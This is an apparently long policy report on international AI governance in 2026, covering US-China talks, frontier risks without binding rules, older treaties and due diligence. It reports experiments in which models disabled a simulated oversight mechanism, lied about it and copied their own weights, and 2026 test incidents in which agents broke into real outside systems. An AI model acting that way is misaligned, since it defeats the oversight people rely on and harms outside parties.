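Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed to start government talks on AI, but they signed nothing on it, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more positive, crediting the meeting with making the treatment of AI more pragmatic. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials saw a benefit for Washington even without much trust, because talks could reveal China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

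The September talks were the first on AI between the US and China under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The Biden administration had held one round in Geneva in May 2024. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each country alert the other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing didn't immediately say whether it accepted.

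Four days later, as Xi's White House visit began, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. But Xi urged safeguards during the visit, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that on 26 September both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications.

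*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the two countries' talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. The talks and the rejection are easier to reconcile if the American objection is to rules for companies, because a channel between governments doesn't require developers to do anything.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent described the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. According to EconoTimes, China's Foreign Ministry published a written account in which Xi called for keeping AI under human control, but it described no agreed safety mechanism.

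| Meeting | What officials announced | Public record | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Government talks on AI | Announcements, with nothing signed | What the talks would decide |
| Washington, September | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Separate written lists from each government | Which incidents to report |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's interview with NBC | What "minimum" means |
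| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military action | Bessent's interview with CNBC | What counts as major, and how either side would check |
| Shenzhen, November | Xi's call for human control of AI | Written account by China's Foreign Ministry | Any mechanism |

The September channel has the firmest basis because both governments put it in writing. The public knows about the military understanding mainly from Bessent's spoken account, and neither side has explained how it will work, as *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their written accounts.

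Bessent's wording would also allow a commander to approve a major military operation and leave AI to choose each target, since it would only ban launching one "without a human being involved." It doesn't cover how companies train or test models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could agree to more in writing there.

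### The argument that only a crisis will help

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, a London policy institute, think these obstacles are too deep for better summits or clearer principles to remove. They argue that fast progress towards global governance may be possible only after an AI crisis, because a highly visible disaster would make doing nothing harder politically and briefly weaken the people who normally block agreements. Their examples of such a disaster include a frozen financial system, misuse of autonomous weapons and loss of control over an AI system. They stress that they don't want a crisis and that one wouldn't guarantee good rules.

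Chernobyl is the paper's most persuasive precedent. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance. But the International Atomic Energy Agency was almost thirty years old and already had non-binding guidelines on both subjects. This supports another of the paper's findings, that crises more often bring existing arrangements into use than create new ones (Chatham House). The two conventions were also narrow, and a treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants themselves followed only in 1994.

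The paper's other precedents are more mixed. The 2007–08 financial crisis led to tougher international standards for banks, and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack strengthened national cyber agencies. But the worldwide response to COVID-19 was disjointed, even though millions died and the World Health Organization already existed. A few chosen cases can show how a crisis might lead to agreement, but not how often that happens.

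The events of 2026 were a small test of the argument. After AI agents broke into real systems, governments produced two voluntary declarations, and the United States and China agreed on their incident channel. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas, and they could reply that the shock was too small to produce more. But the theory is hard to disprove if any failure to agree can be explained by saying the crisis wasn't bad enough.

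The argument also fits frontier AI less well than it fits banking. Governments can rescue banks after a crash, but people might not be able to reverse a loss of control over AI. Governments also tend to regulate whatever caused the last disaster, so an accident with an autonomous weapon might lead to rules on weapons but not on training frontier models. And if Washington traced a major cyberattack to a Chinese model, it might end the talks instead of speeding them up.

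The paper's practical advice is stronger than its prediction. It recommends drafting treaty text and agreeing on unacceptable risks now, so that governments don't have to improvise after a disaster. That work would be just as useful if an American election, rather than a disaster, created the opening for a treaty.

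## Which frontier risks are left without rules?

All frontier risks are left without rules, if a rule means a binding duty that an international AI instrument places on the company that trains the model. The voluntary texts cover weapons, cyberattacks and stolen models to some extent, but they have very little on how companies use unreleased models or let AI carry out AI research.

### Why use-based rules miss these risks

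A model that can find and exploit software flaws acquires most of this ability in training, often before anyone has bought a product that runs on it. The developer can influence what the model learns at this stage. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. A hospital that later buys a scheduling tool built on such a model can't make that choice. It can turn off some of the tool's features, but this doesn't change the underlying model.

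The ability then spreads with the model. A small number of models now support products in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can affect all of these sectors at once. Even models from different companies may share weaknesses, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. Under use-based rules, a bank regulator checks whether a lending tool treats applicants fairly, and a health regulator checks whether a diagnostic tool is accurate. Both could do their jobs fully without checking whether the underlying model can break into a power company's network, because neither product is meant for that.

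An AI system can also cause harm before it is released. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems that are more capable than the ones they sell. Engineers test these models and use them on the company's own software. Rules about hiring or policing don't cover this work, and neither do rules that start at release.

Timing is also a problem. Schwab and colleagues point out that the target of a prohibition affects how a government can enforce it. A ban on a capability requires officials to test models in advance, a ban on a use requires them to monitor what people do, and a ban on an outcome leads to incident reports and lawsuits afterwards. The national rules in their study prohibit uses nearly four times as often as capabilities, so enforcement mostly starts after someone has broken a rule.

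Waiting until harm occurs is tolerable when a court can remedy it, as when an employer compensates applicants it rejected unfairly, but no remedy can undo a pandemic. Use-based rules also rely on a person choosing how the AI is used. Laws against hacking deter people, but an AI agent may break into a system that its operators never meant it to access.

After training, the risk of losing control of a system still depends partly on its internet access, its permissions and the importance of the equipment it can reach. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) argues that evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, and not just the model. This is a good argument against rules that cover only the model. But most of the international texts have the opposite fault, because few of their rules apply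 before somebody deploys a system.

### The evidence for each risk

The safety report and the UN panel's report are the main international assessments of these risks. They aren't fully independent, because Bengio chaired the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the safety report repeatedly. The panel's report is more recent, so it could include another half-year of progress.

**Loss of control.** Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for losing control of an AI system: it must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and be in surroundings that give it the opportunity.

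Laboratory experiments provide some evidence of this ability. When researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In the same research, a model copied what it took to be its own weights to a new server. But models couldn't reliably complete other steps they would need to keep running independently, such as passing identity checks to rent computing power.

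A harmful tendency can arise by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Nobody could have seen during training that the agent had learned to reach a place rather than collect a coin.

Experts disagree widely about how likely a severe loss of control is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. The United Nations panel sounds more worried, finding that the risk grows significantly as agents gain independence and that there are no scientific guarantees they will follow instructions. But both reports rely heavily on artificial experiments, and a model that cheats after researchers tell it to succeed at all costs may not cheat in ordinary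 work.

**CBRN uplift.** The evidence that models contain useful information about weapons is much stronger than the evidence that they help people make them. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. One study found that models without safeguards helped substantially more than the internet alone on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they had small samples and tested weaker models.

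Researchers often have to use harmless stand-ins because a realistic experiment could break national security laws or weapons treaties. The United Nations panel concluded that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse, but that the extent of the risk is still poorly understood. The panel did not cover military programmes, which were outside its mandate.

An agreement limited to the largest general-purpose models could miss specialised biological tools, which include some of the software most relevant to biological weapons. A general-purpose agent can, however, make these tools easier for a novice to operate. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the best-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

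The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, because attackers already use AI. In November 2025, a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion, while people made only the critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out entirely on its own.

These abilities improved quickly in the following months. The United Nations panel reports that advanced models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla used such models to help fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from roughly 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. On a test of whether agents can reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

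Firefox's users benefited from those discoveries. It is harder to prove that AI has increased the number of attacks, because companies may simply be detecting more of them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses incident records up to the end of August. It rates the evidence of AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud as strong and the actual harm from misuse and crime as substantial.

In **AI-driven AI research**, AI does part of the work of building its successors. On one benchmark, agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The United Nations panel treats these results as a minimum because models have improved since, and METR's November findings support that view. AI developers were reportedly generating 75% of their new code with AI by the time of the panel's report.

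Some forecasters expect a feedback loop in which better models speed up the research that produces better models. The panel's members think such a loop would also make AI harder to control. Nobody knows how strong it would be. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. A government that wanted to find out would need information from inside the companies, where the research takes place.

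**Theft of model weights.** A developer can monitor how customers use a model on its own servers and block those who misuse it. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without being monitored or blocked. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, present similar problems, since developers can't recall them and users can remove their safeguards more easily. Theft matters most for closed models, because open weights are already free. It could also let criminals or a foreign government run a model that a company had judged too dangerous to release.

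### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that no customer had put to use did real harm. Two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, published accounts of such incidents in July, alongside the UK's AI Security Institute.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed four of these cases between 30 July and 9 September. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three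 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

In Anthropic's cases, "escape" is too strong a word, because people made the first mistake by leaving the connection open. But the models were also at fault. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. Isolating the test better would have prevented the damage but would not have corrected this behaviour.

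No international AI instrument legally required anyone to prevent these incidents. Under the Hiroshima code, developers should run tests in secure environments, but the code is voluntary, as are the risk assessments in the Seoul commitments.

The Council of Europe's convention would have added little, since it was not yet in force and mostly exempts research. If Britain ratifies it, the convention's full rules will apply to the AI Security Institute because it is a public authority, but the government may be able to exempt a particular test as research or on national security grounds.

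Reporting was voluntary too. The fourth action in the Hiroshima code encourages developers to work towards sharing incident reports with governments and one another, but it doesn't set a deadline or specify what the reports must contain. The companies deserve credit for what they published, but outsiders learned mainly what each company chose to disclose. None of these instruments gave an independent body the power to examine the companies' logs or interview their staff.

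A failed break-in can reveal as much about a model as a successful one, but is even less likely to become known. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law, which found that neither law requires near misses to be reported. Police and courts can still respond to a break-in under ordinary computer-crime or liability law, depending on the country, but they usually start with the damage rather than the model that caused it.

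### Six risks and five instruments

The table shows how five international AI instruments deal with these risks. "Absent" means the text doesn't name the risk, though a general clause may still cover it. "Voluntary" means the text contains a non-binding request or promise to act on the risk. "Duty" means a binding obligation aimed at the risk, but none of the cells qualifies.

| Risk | OECD principles | Council of Europe convention | Bletchley Declaration | Hiroshima code | Seoul company commitments |
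|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Voluntary: override and safe retirement (1.4) | Absent; general risk duty (Art. 16) | Mentioned (passage on frontier risks) | Voluntary in part: models that copy themselves (Action 1) | Absent; general promise on severe risks (I–IV) |
| CBRN uplift | Absent | Absent; general risk duty (Art. 16) | Mentioned in part: biotechnology (same passage) | Voluntary (Action 1) | Absent; general promise (I–IV) |
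| Cyberattack | Absent | Absent; general risk duty (Art. 16) | Mentioned (same passage) | Voluntary (Action 1) | Absent; general promise (I–IV) |
| Internal deployment | Absent | Absent; research mostly exempt (Art. 3(3)) | Absent | Absent; general measures during development (Action 1) | Absent; risk assessment during training (I) |
| AI-driven AI research | Absent | Absent; research mostly exempt (Art. 3(3)) | Absent | Voluntary in part: models that train other models (Action 1) | Absent; general promise (I–IV) |
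| Theft of model weights | Absent | Absent | Absent | Voluntary (Action 6) | Voluntary (III) |

The Hiroshima code has the widest coverage by some distance. The convention's general duty in Article 16 is binding, but a government could satisfy it without ever asking whether a model helps people make weapons. (Treaties on biological and chemical weapons cover part of that risk, but they aren't AI instruments.)

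Of the risks in the table, internal deployment has the weakest coverage. The shutdown commitment in the Paris Declaration helped slightly, but a company could meet it without telling anyone what its unreleased models were doing. The company could also have a working off switch and not use it because its staff hadn't noticed a problem.

AI-driven research is almost as neglected. The Hiroshima code covers only one part of it, asking developers to consider models that train other models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* lists capabilities from initiatives on AI "red lines": unauthorised self-replication, deception, power-seeking, cyberattacks and help with producing weapons. AI-driven research is not on the list. This may be because it is harder to object to. A company that uses AI to fix its own code is doing nothing wrong, and there is no obvious point at which further automation becomes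 dangerous.

Some blanks in the table matter more than others. The OECD's principles were never meant to list catastrophic risks, so it would be unfair to criticise them for omitting the theft of model weights. The entries marked "voluntary" also vary in strength. Under the Seoul commitments, companies promised to describe their security controls for unreleased weights, but each could decide how strong those controls should be.

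### An attempt to score the coverage

In 2026 an independent analyst scored a wider set of 21 AI governance instruments on how they address 29 kinds of risk. The mean score was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 3. An instrument received 0 if it didn't mention a risk, 1 if it mentioned the risk without any working provision, 2 if it had specific provisions, and 3 if it also had some means of enforcing them, such as audits or penalties.

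The analyst also grouped the 29 risks into eight categories, which gives 168 pairings of an instrument with a category. The instrument didn't address the category in 58% of the pairings and only mentioned it in 30%. It had substantive provisions in 10% and enforcement in 2%.

These figures cover 21 instruments, which include the Bletchley Declaration but also two EU laws, an American risk management framework and the safety policies of individual companies, so they aren't a measure of international law. Company policies scored highest on controlling AI. Anthropic's averaged 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act. Nearly all the scores of 3 went to the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. The international instruments in the sample therefore had next to no enforcement, which is a more useful finding here than the overall mean.

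Averaging also gives specialised texts low scores. A treaty that dealt perfectly with loss of control and nothing else would get 3 of 87 possible points, an average of about 0.1, even though it would do more about that risk than a dozen declarations that mentioned every risk. The scores depend on one person's choice of instruments and reading of the texts, and the analyst acknowledged that the scale can't distinguish a well-drafted provision from a poor one. The results reasonably support the claim that governments mention risks much more often than they regulate them, but differences of a few hundredths between averages mean very little.

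### Present harms and future harms

Many people think governments should deal with the harm AI is already doing before they worry about losing control of it. If they are right, use-based rules may be the right design, since they apply where people get hurt.

The worst loss-of-control scenarios remain hypothetical, while AI is already doing plenty of harm to identifiable victims. According to the United Nations panel, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child abuse in 2025. Families have gone to court alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides. Schwab and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database, which collects accounts of harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

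The panel also gives a practical reason for regulating uses. A chatbot may be good at writing up a doctor's notes but dangerous when a patient asks it for a diagnosis, even though the technology is the same. Medical regulators already know how to assess a tool that makes one kind of diagnosis. The panel concluded that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them.

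This case is persuasive for hiring, lending and policing. A capability test can't show whether an employer will use a system to discriminate, so capability-based rules would be a poor substitute for use-based ones.

But not all present harms come from particular uses. Cyberattacks, for example, depend on what a model can do. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, can appear in any product built on the model. The United Nations panel traces it to people's preference for answers that agree with them, and links it to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. A rule for therapy apps would miss much of the problem, because people also confide in general-purpose chatbots.

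The panel's optimism about existing instruments is also hard to reconcile with the rest of its report. Its members write that institutions built to oversee static models don't fit agents that act in the real world without an identifiable person in charge. They may mean that the legal tools exist but the institutions to use them don't. Even then, someone would have to decide which tool applies to a company's unreleased model.

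A harder disagreement is about how regulators should use their few technical staff, since time spent on an unlikely catastrophe can't be spent on abuse that is happening now. Bengio and colleagues call this choice an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. How someone resolves it depends largely on whether they expect a mild warning before a severe accident. The test incidents of 2026 were one such warning, but some risks may not give one.

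In the 2026 scoring, alignment and control had the highest average of the eight categories, at 1.04, while risks to people and society scored 0.35 and economic risks 0.30. Frontier risks therefore weren't the most neglected, although much of their lead came from voluntary company policies. People worried about jobs also have good reason to criticize the instruments.

Some duties would help with both kinds of harm and impose little burden if the catastrophic forecasts proved wrong. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a requirement to test them and report serious incidents would apply to far fewer firms than a rule for everyone who uses AI. The same evaluators could check whether a model can hack and whether it tends to encourage a suicidal user, and a hospital could read the results before buying a product built on that model.

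## Do older treaties and general international law fill the gap?

Older treaties and general international law fill part of the gap. Treaties already ban biological and chemical weapons and require governments to outlaw computer break-ins, whether or not AI is involved. Under general international law, governments are also expected to prevent serious harm to other countries from their own territory. But most of these duties concern the weapon or the break-in, and nearly all of them fall on states, leaving the company that trained the model with hardly any.

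### The case for a smaller gap

International lawyers rarely write a new rule for each new tool. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the laws of war apply to every kind of weapon, including future ones. By the same reasoning, a state that builds a plague weapon violates the Biological Weapons Convention whether its scientists learned how from a textbook or a chatbot. An AI treaty that doesn't mention pathogens may therefore leave no gap, because the convention has covered them since 1975.

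Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, a post for the Institute for Law & AI, accepts that human rights law and the laws of war already limit certain uses of AI significantly. But Baker points out that rules on harmful uses work mainly against deliberate misuse, not against malfunction or loss of control. How well an older rule covers these other risks therefore depends largely on whether it requires intent to harm.

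### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 member states, including the United States and China. Article I bans them from developing, producing or keeping biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. IDSA (2024), an Indian defence institute, says this focus on purpose has "future-proofed" the ban against new science. But NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a paper written for a biosecurity competition, argues that technology is outpacing the definition and creating an "accountability vacuum".

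IDSA has the better argument on pathogens, since an AI-designed virus is still a biological agent. But an AI model is not a biological agent and has many peaceful uses, so a company can train one that contains a great deal of information about making pathogens without anyone breaching Article I.

Article IV is more promising because it requires each state to take any measures necessary to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory. The duty to prevent covers future risks, so a government could cite the article as a reason to test frontier models. But the treaty leaves the choice of measures to each state, so a government could also decide that an ordinary criminal law was enough.

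Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention bars states from transferring biological weapons to any recipient and from helping others to acquire them. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), paraphrases the second part as a ban on helping "anyone". In that part, the treaty mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations, though later review conferences have read the article as also covering recipients within a country.

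The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the work. The paper also notes that the United States rejected a proposed verification method out of concern for proprietary information, an objection that AI companies would probably repeat. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify the treaty. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes such ideas as largely untested. Even if they worked, they would use AI to look for weapons programmes and wouldn't involve inspecting AI models.

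The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter. It has 193 members and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and it forbids states from helping "anyone" make a chemical weapon. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures*, a guide from a non-profit that helps states carry out such treaties, explains that members must back their obligations with criminal laws. These laws must cover companies as well as people. In any country that had implemented the treaty properly, a developer would be committing a crime if it knowingly helped a group make nerve gas, but probably not if it sold the group an ordinary subscription without knowing its plans.

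The inspectors visit plants that make certain chemicals, according to *Information About the Convention* from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Data centres don't make these chemicals, so the inspections don't cover them. A working group of the OPCW's scientific advisers published a report on AI in March 2026, and the group's terms of reference included the risks and signs of misuse (OPCW, 2026). The group can advise, but it can't extend inspections to AI developers.

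### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council wrote Resolution 1540 in 2004 to deal with terrorists and other private groups. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it could set binding rules even for countries that had joined none of the weapons treaties, according to a Chatham House briefing paper.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* bars states from supporting private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It requires states to pass and enforce laws against such groups and anyone who assists them, and to control "related materials". Whether the resolution covers AI depends largely on how it defines that phrase. The definition includes materials, equipment and technology that "could be used" to make the weapons, but only if a treaty, a multilateral arrangement or a national control list already covers them. A frontier model that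 appears on no list is therefore excluded, unlike a fermenter on an export control list.

In *New technologies and AI*, Punzi (2024) wants the Council to extend the resolution to AI explicitly, partly because the resolution seems to leave out dual-use technology. But its words "could be used" describe dual-use technology fairly exactly. The obstacle is the lists, and a government can change its own list without waiting for the Council. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the American export control list, though the Trump administration dropped the rule in May.

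If a state listed model weights as useful for making these weapons, it would arguably have to make sure that developers secured them, because the resolution requires states to protect related materials in production, use and storage. Protecting weights against theft, which the AI instruments leave voluntary, would then become a legal duty. That duty would not address cyberattacks or loss of control, which are outside the resolution's subject.

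Enforcement is also weak. In 2025, the chair of the committee that oversees the resolution told the Council that full implementation "remains a long-term task", according to the United Nations. What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) reported that the Council had not yet appointed a new chair by 13 March 2026, three days before the committee's annual briefing.

### War, computer crime and exports

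The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. Governments in the UN talks on autonomous weapons agree that these laws apply to such weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them. Bruun and colleagues report that some states think this existing law is sufficient.

Even in peacetime, Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use. If an army adds a frontier model to a targeting system, its lawyers must review that system, but they don't have to examine what else the model can do, and the developer has no duty to help them. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, although it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

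The main cybercrime treaty is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001. The UN adopted a second treaty in December 2024, but it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Both require states to criminalize entering a computer system without permission, but only when a person does so intentionally. The intent requirement seriously limits how the treaties apply to AI agents, because prosecutors can't prosecute a model and would struggle to prove a person's intent in cases like the test incidents of summer 2026.

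Both treaties also cover hacking tools, but mostly those designed or adapted primarily for crime. A frontier model that writes spreadsheets and also finds software flaws does not fit that description. Even when a person is clearly guilty, the AI agent may have run in one country and done damage in another. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that Britain might extend its courts' jurisdiction over cross-border crimes that AI agents facilitate.

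Multilateral export controls come closest to regulating technology before anyone misuses it. In the Australia Group, governments agree on lists of pathogens, chemicals and equipment whose export they will license. The Wassenaar Arrangement does the same for conventional arms and dual-use technology. Neither is legally binding, and China is not a member of either. Wassenaar also makes decisions by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the arrangement's lists.

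Both arrangements generally exempt technology that is already public, so they are poorly suited to controlling open-weight models. A licence for the weights also doesn't cover most foreign customers, because they use a closed model over the internet and never receive a copy. A regulator could argue that detailed instructions for producing a listed pathogen are themselves controlled technology and that sending them abroad is an export, but it would first have to find out about the conversation in which the model gave them.

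### What a government owes other countries

Under the general rule of due diligence, a state must not knowingly let its territory be a base for serious harm to other states, and it must take reasonable care to prevent such harm. The rule applies even without a banned weapon or criminal intent. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships and killed more than forty sailors. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the court concluded that Albania must have known about them, and Albania had given no warning.

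If a developer lost control of a model during a test and the model shut down a hospital network in another country, that country would have to show what the developer's government knew. No government can plausibly claim not to know about frontier risk in general. Twenty-eight countries recognised the danger at Bletchley, and the UAE Mission to the UN has warned the Security Council that private groups could use AI to acquire weapons of mass destruction.

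A government can more plausibly claim ignorance about a single unreleased model, because no international instrument requires the company to report on it. This gives governments a reason not to test their companies' models, since a government that knows less has less to answer for. Courts can partly correct this by asking what a government should have known, but they have not yet had the chance to do so for AI.

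The injured country would next argue about how much care was reasonable. This depends on how serious the danger is and what the government is able to do, so more would be expected of the United States than of a state with no AI experts. Even voluntary texts help here, because once the G7 has endorsed testing before release and leading companies have promised it, a government can hardly argue that requiring it would have been unreasonable.

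The ICJ's July 2025 opinion on climate change is a helpful precedent because the court advised that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate the emissions of private companies. The opinion concerned environmental harm, however, and governments disagree about how far the same duty applies to computers. UN experts listed this duty in 2015 as a voluntary norm for cyberspace. France and the Netherlands regard it as binding there, while Britain doubts that such a rule has formed.

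The type of harm must also have been foreseeable. After the incidents of 2026, a government could foresee that an agent in a badly isolated test might break into an outside system. The government would have a stronger defence if a model failed in a way nobody had described.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. It bases this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when the damage could be irreversible. The argument is serious, but it depends on several disputed steps. Lawyers still debate the principle's legal content, as the paper acknowledges. The United States denies that the main UN human rights covenant applies outside its territory, and China has never ratified it.

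The company's acts don't normally count as the state's own. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, they do if the company exercises government powers or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The ICJ applies this strictly. Although it found in 1986 that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, it didn't treat the rebels' abuses as American acts. Cheap loans, defence contracts or describing the company as a national asset would therefore not be enough, but an order to break into a particular foreign network would be. Due diligence avoids the problem because the government answers for its own carelessness, not for the company's conduct.

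### A model that helps make a pathogen

A hypothetical company in Country A finds in testing that its new model gives novices substantial help with a dangerous pathogen. It releases the model anyway, with weak safeguards. A private group in Country B uses the model to grow the pathogen and infects people in Country C. All three countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention.

| Moment | Company in A | Group in B | Governments of A and B |
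|---|---|---|---|
| Training ends | Has broken no international rule | Not yet involved | Already in breach if they have no law against private biological weapons |
| Tests reveal the danger | Has broken no international rule | Not yet involved | A must act once it learns of the danger, or should have |
| The model goes on sale | May have broken A's own law | Not yet involved | A may be neglecting its duty of care |
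| The group starts work | An accomplice only if it knew, in most legal systems | Commits a crime if B has the laws it must have | B must enforce its law; A must act if it knows |
| People in C fall ill | May face lawsuits | Commits further crimes | A is responsible if its lack of care allowed the harm; so is B |

Country A's position is the most awkward. In a 2007 genocide case, the ICJ held that a state must try to prevent genocide once it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, but is responsible for failing to do so only if genocide occurs. If courts treated pathogens the same way, Country A would have to act when it heard about the test results, but Country C could not establish a breach until people fell ill. However, a state that lacks the laws required by the convention and Resolution 1540 is in breach from the start.

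Country C would also have to prove that reasonable care in Country A could have prevented the harm. Country A would reply that the group might have succeeded using only textbooks and a search engine. The company's records could help settle this, but Country C has no right to see them.

A state seeking redress might not find a court either. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has accepted it in general. The Biological Weapons Convention allows a complaint to the Security Council, where both have a veto. Victims could sue the company instead, but Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, shows how uncertain that would be. Courts would first have to settle which country's law applied. Tran gives the example of a medical chatbot that a company in Southeast Asia builds on an American model. The local company may well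 be liable for bad advice, but the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

### New interpretations or new rules

Some scholars conclude that existing law mainly needs interpretation. Druzin and colleagues think the basic legal framework would already exist if their argument succeeded. The climate opinion shows that judges can derive duties to regulate companies from very general rules. Governments could also do some of the interpreting themselves. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have often used their review conferences to agree on how to interpret it, and the next conference is due by 2027. They could declare that the "necessary" measures in Article IV include testing whether frontier models can help with pathogens. This would be much quicker than a new treaty, though it would need consensus.

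Others think the law addresses the wrong actors. Figueroa (2025), in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, objects that international law deals mainly with states and doesn't match the way the AI industry works. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, sees power moving from governments to companies and notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked for 2022. Baker adds that a treaty could impose duties directly on companies, but that treaties rarely do so and states would probably still have to enforce those duties.

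Treaties that bind states can still reach companies through national law. Chemical companies, for example, admit inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention because national laws require them to. But AI lacks an agreed statement of what governments must require from developers. The standard of "reasonable care" doesn't specify which tests a ministry should order or when a company must stop training.

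The complaint about timing applies to most of these rules, but Article IV and Resolution 1540 require governments to act before an attack. Both could be interpreted to cover much AI misuse, because they deal with weapons that states have already agreed to ban. Existing law is harder to extend to loss of control, because no treaty bans an AI system that its operators can't shut down, and the cybercrime treaties depend on a person's intent. Due diligence applies in principle, but the first judgment explaining what it requires of an AI developer's government would probably come years after the accident.

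## Do the EU AI Act and national laws fill the gap?

The EU AI Act fills more of the gap than any treaty because it places binding duties on companies that train general-purpose models. It applies most clearly to models on the EU market and least clearly to those a company uses only internally. California and New York regulate frontier developers more lightly, and China's main rules cover services offered to the public. Most other governments that researchers have studied have only guidance or bills that haven't passed.

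### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

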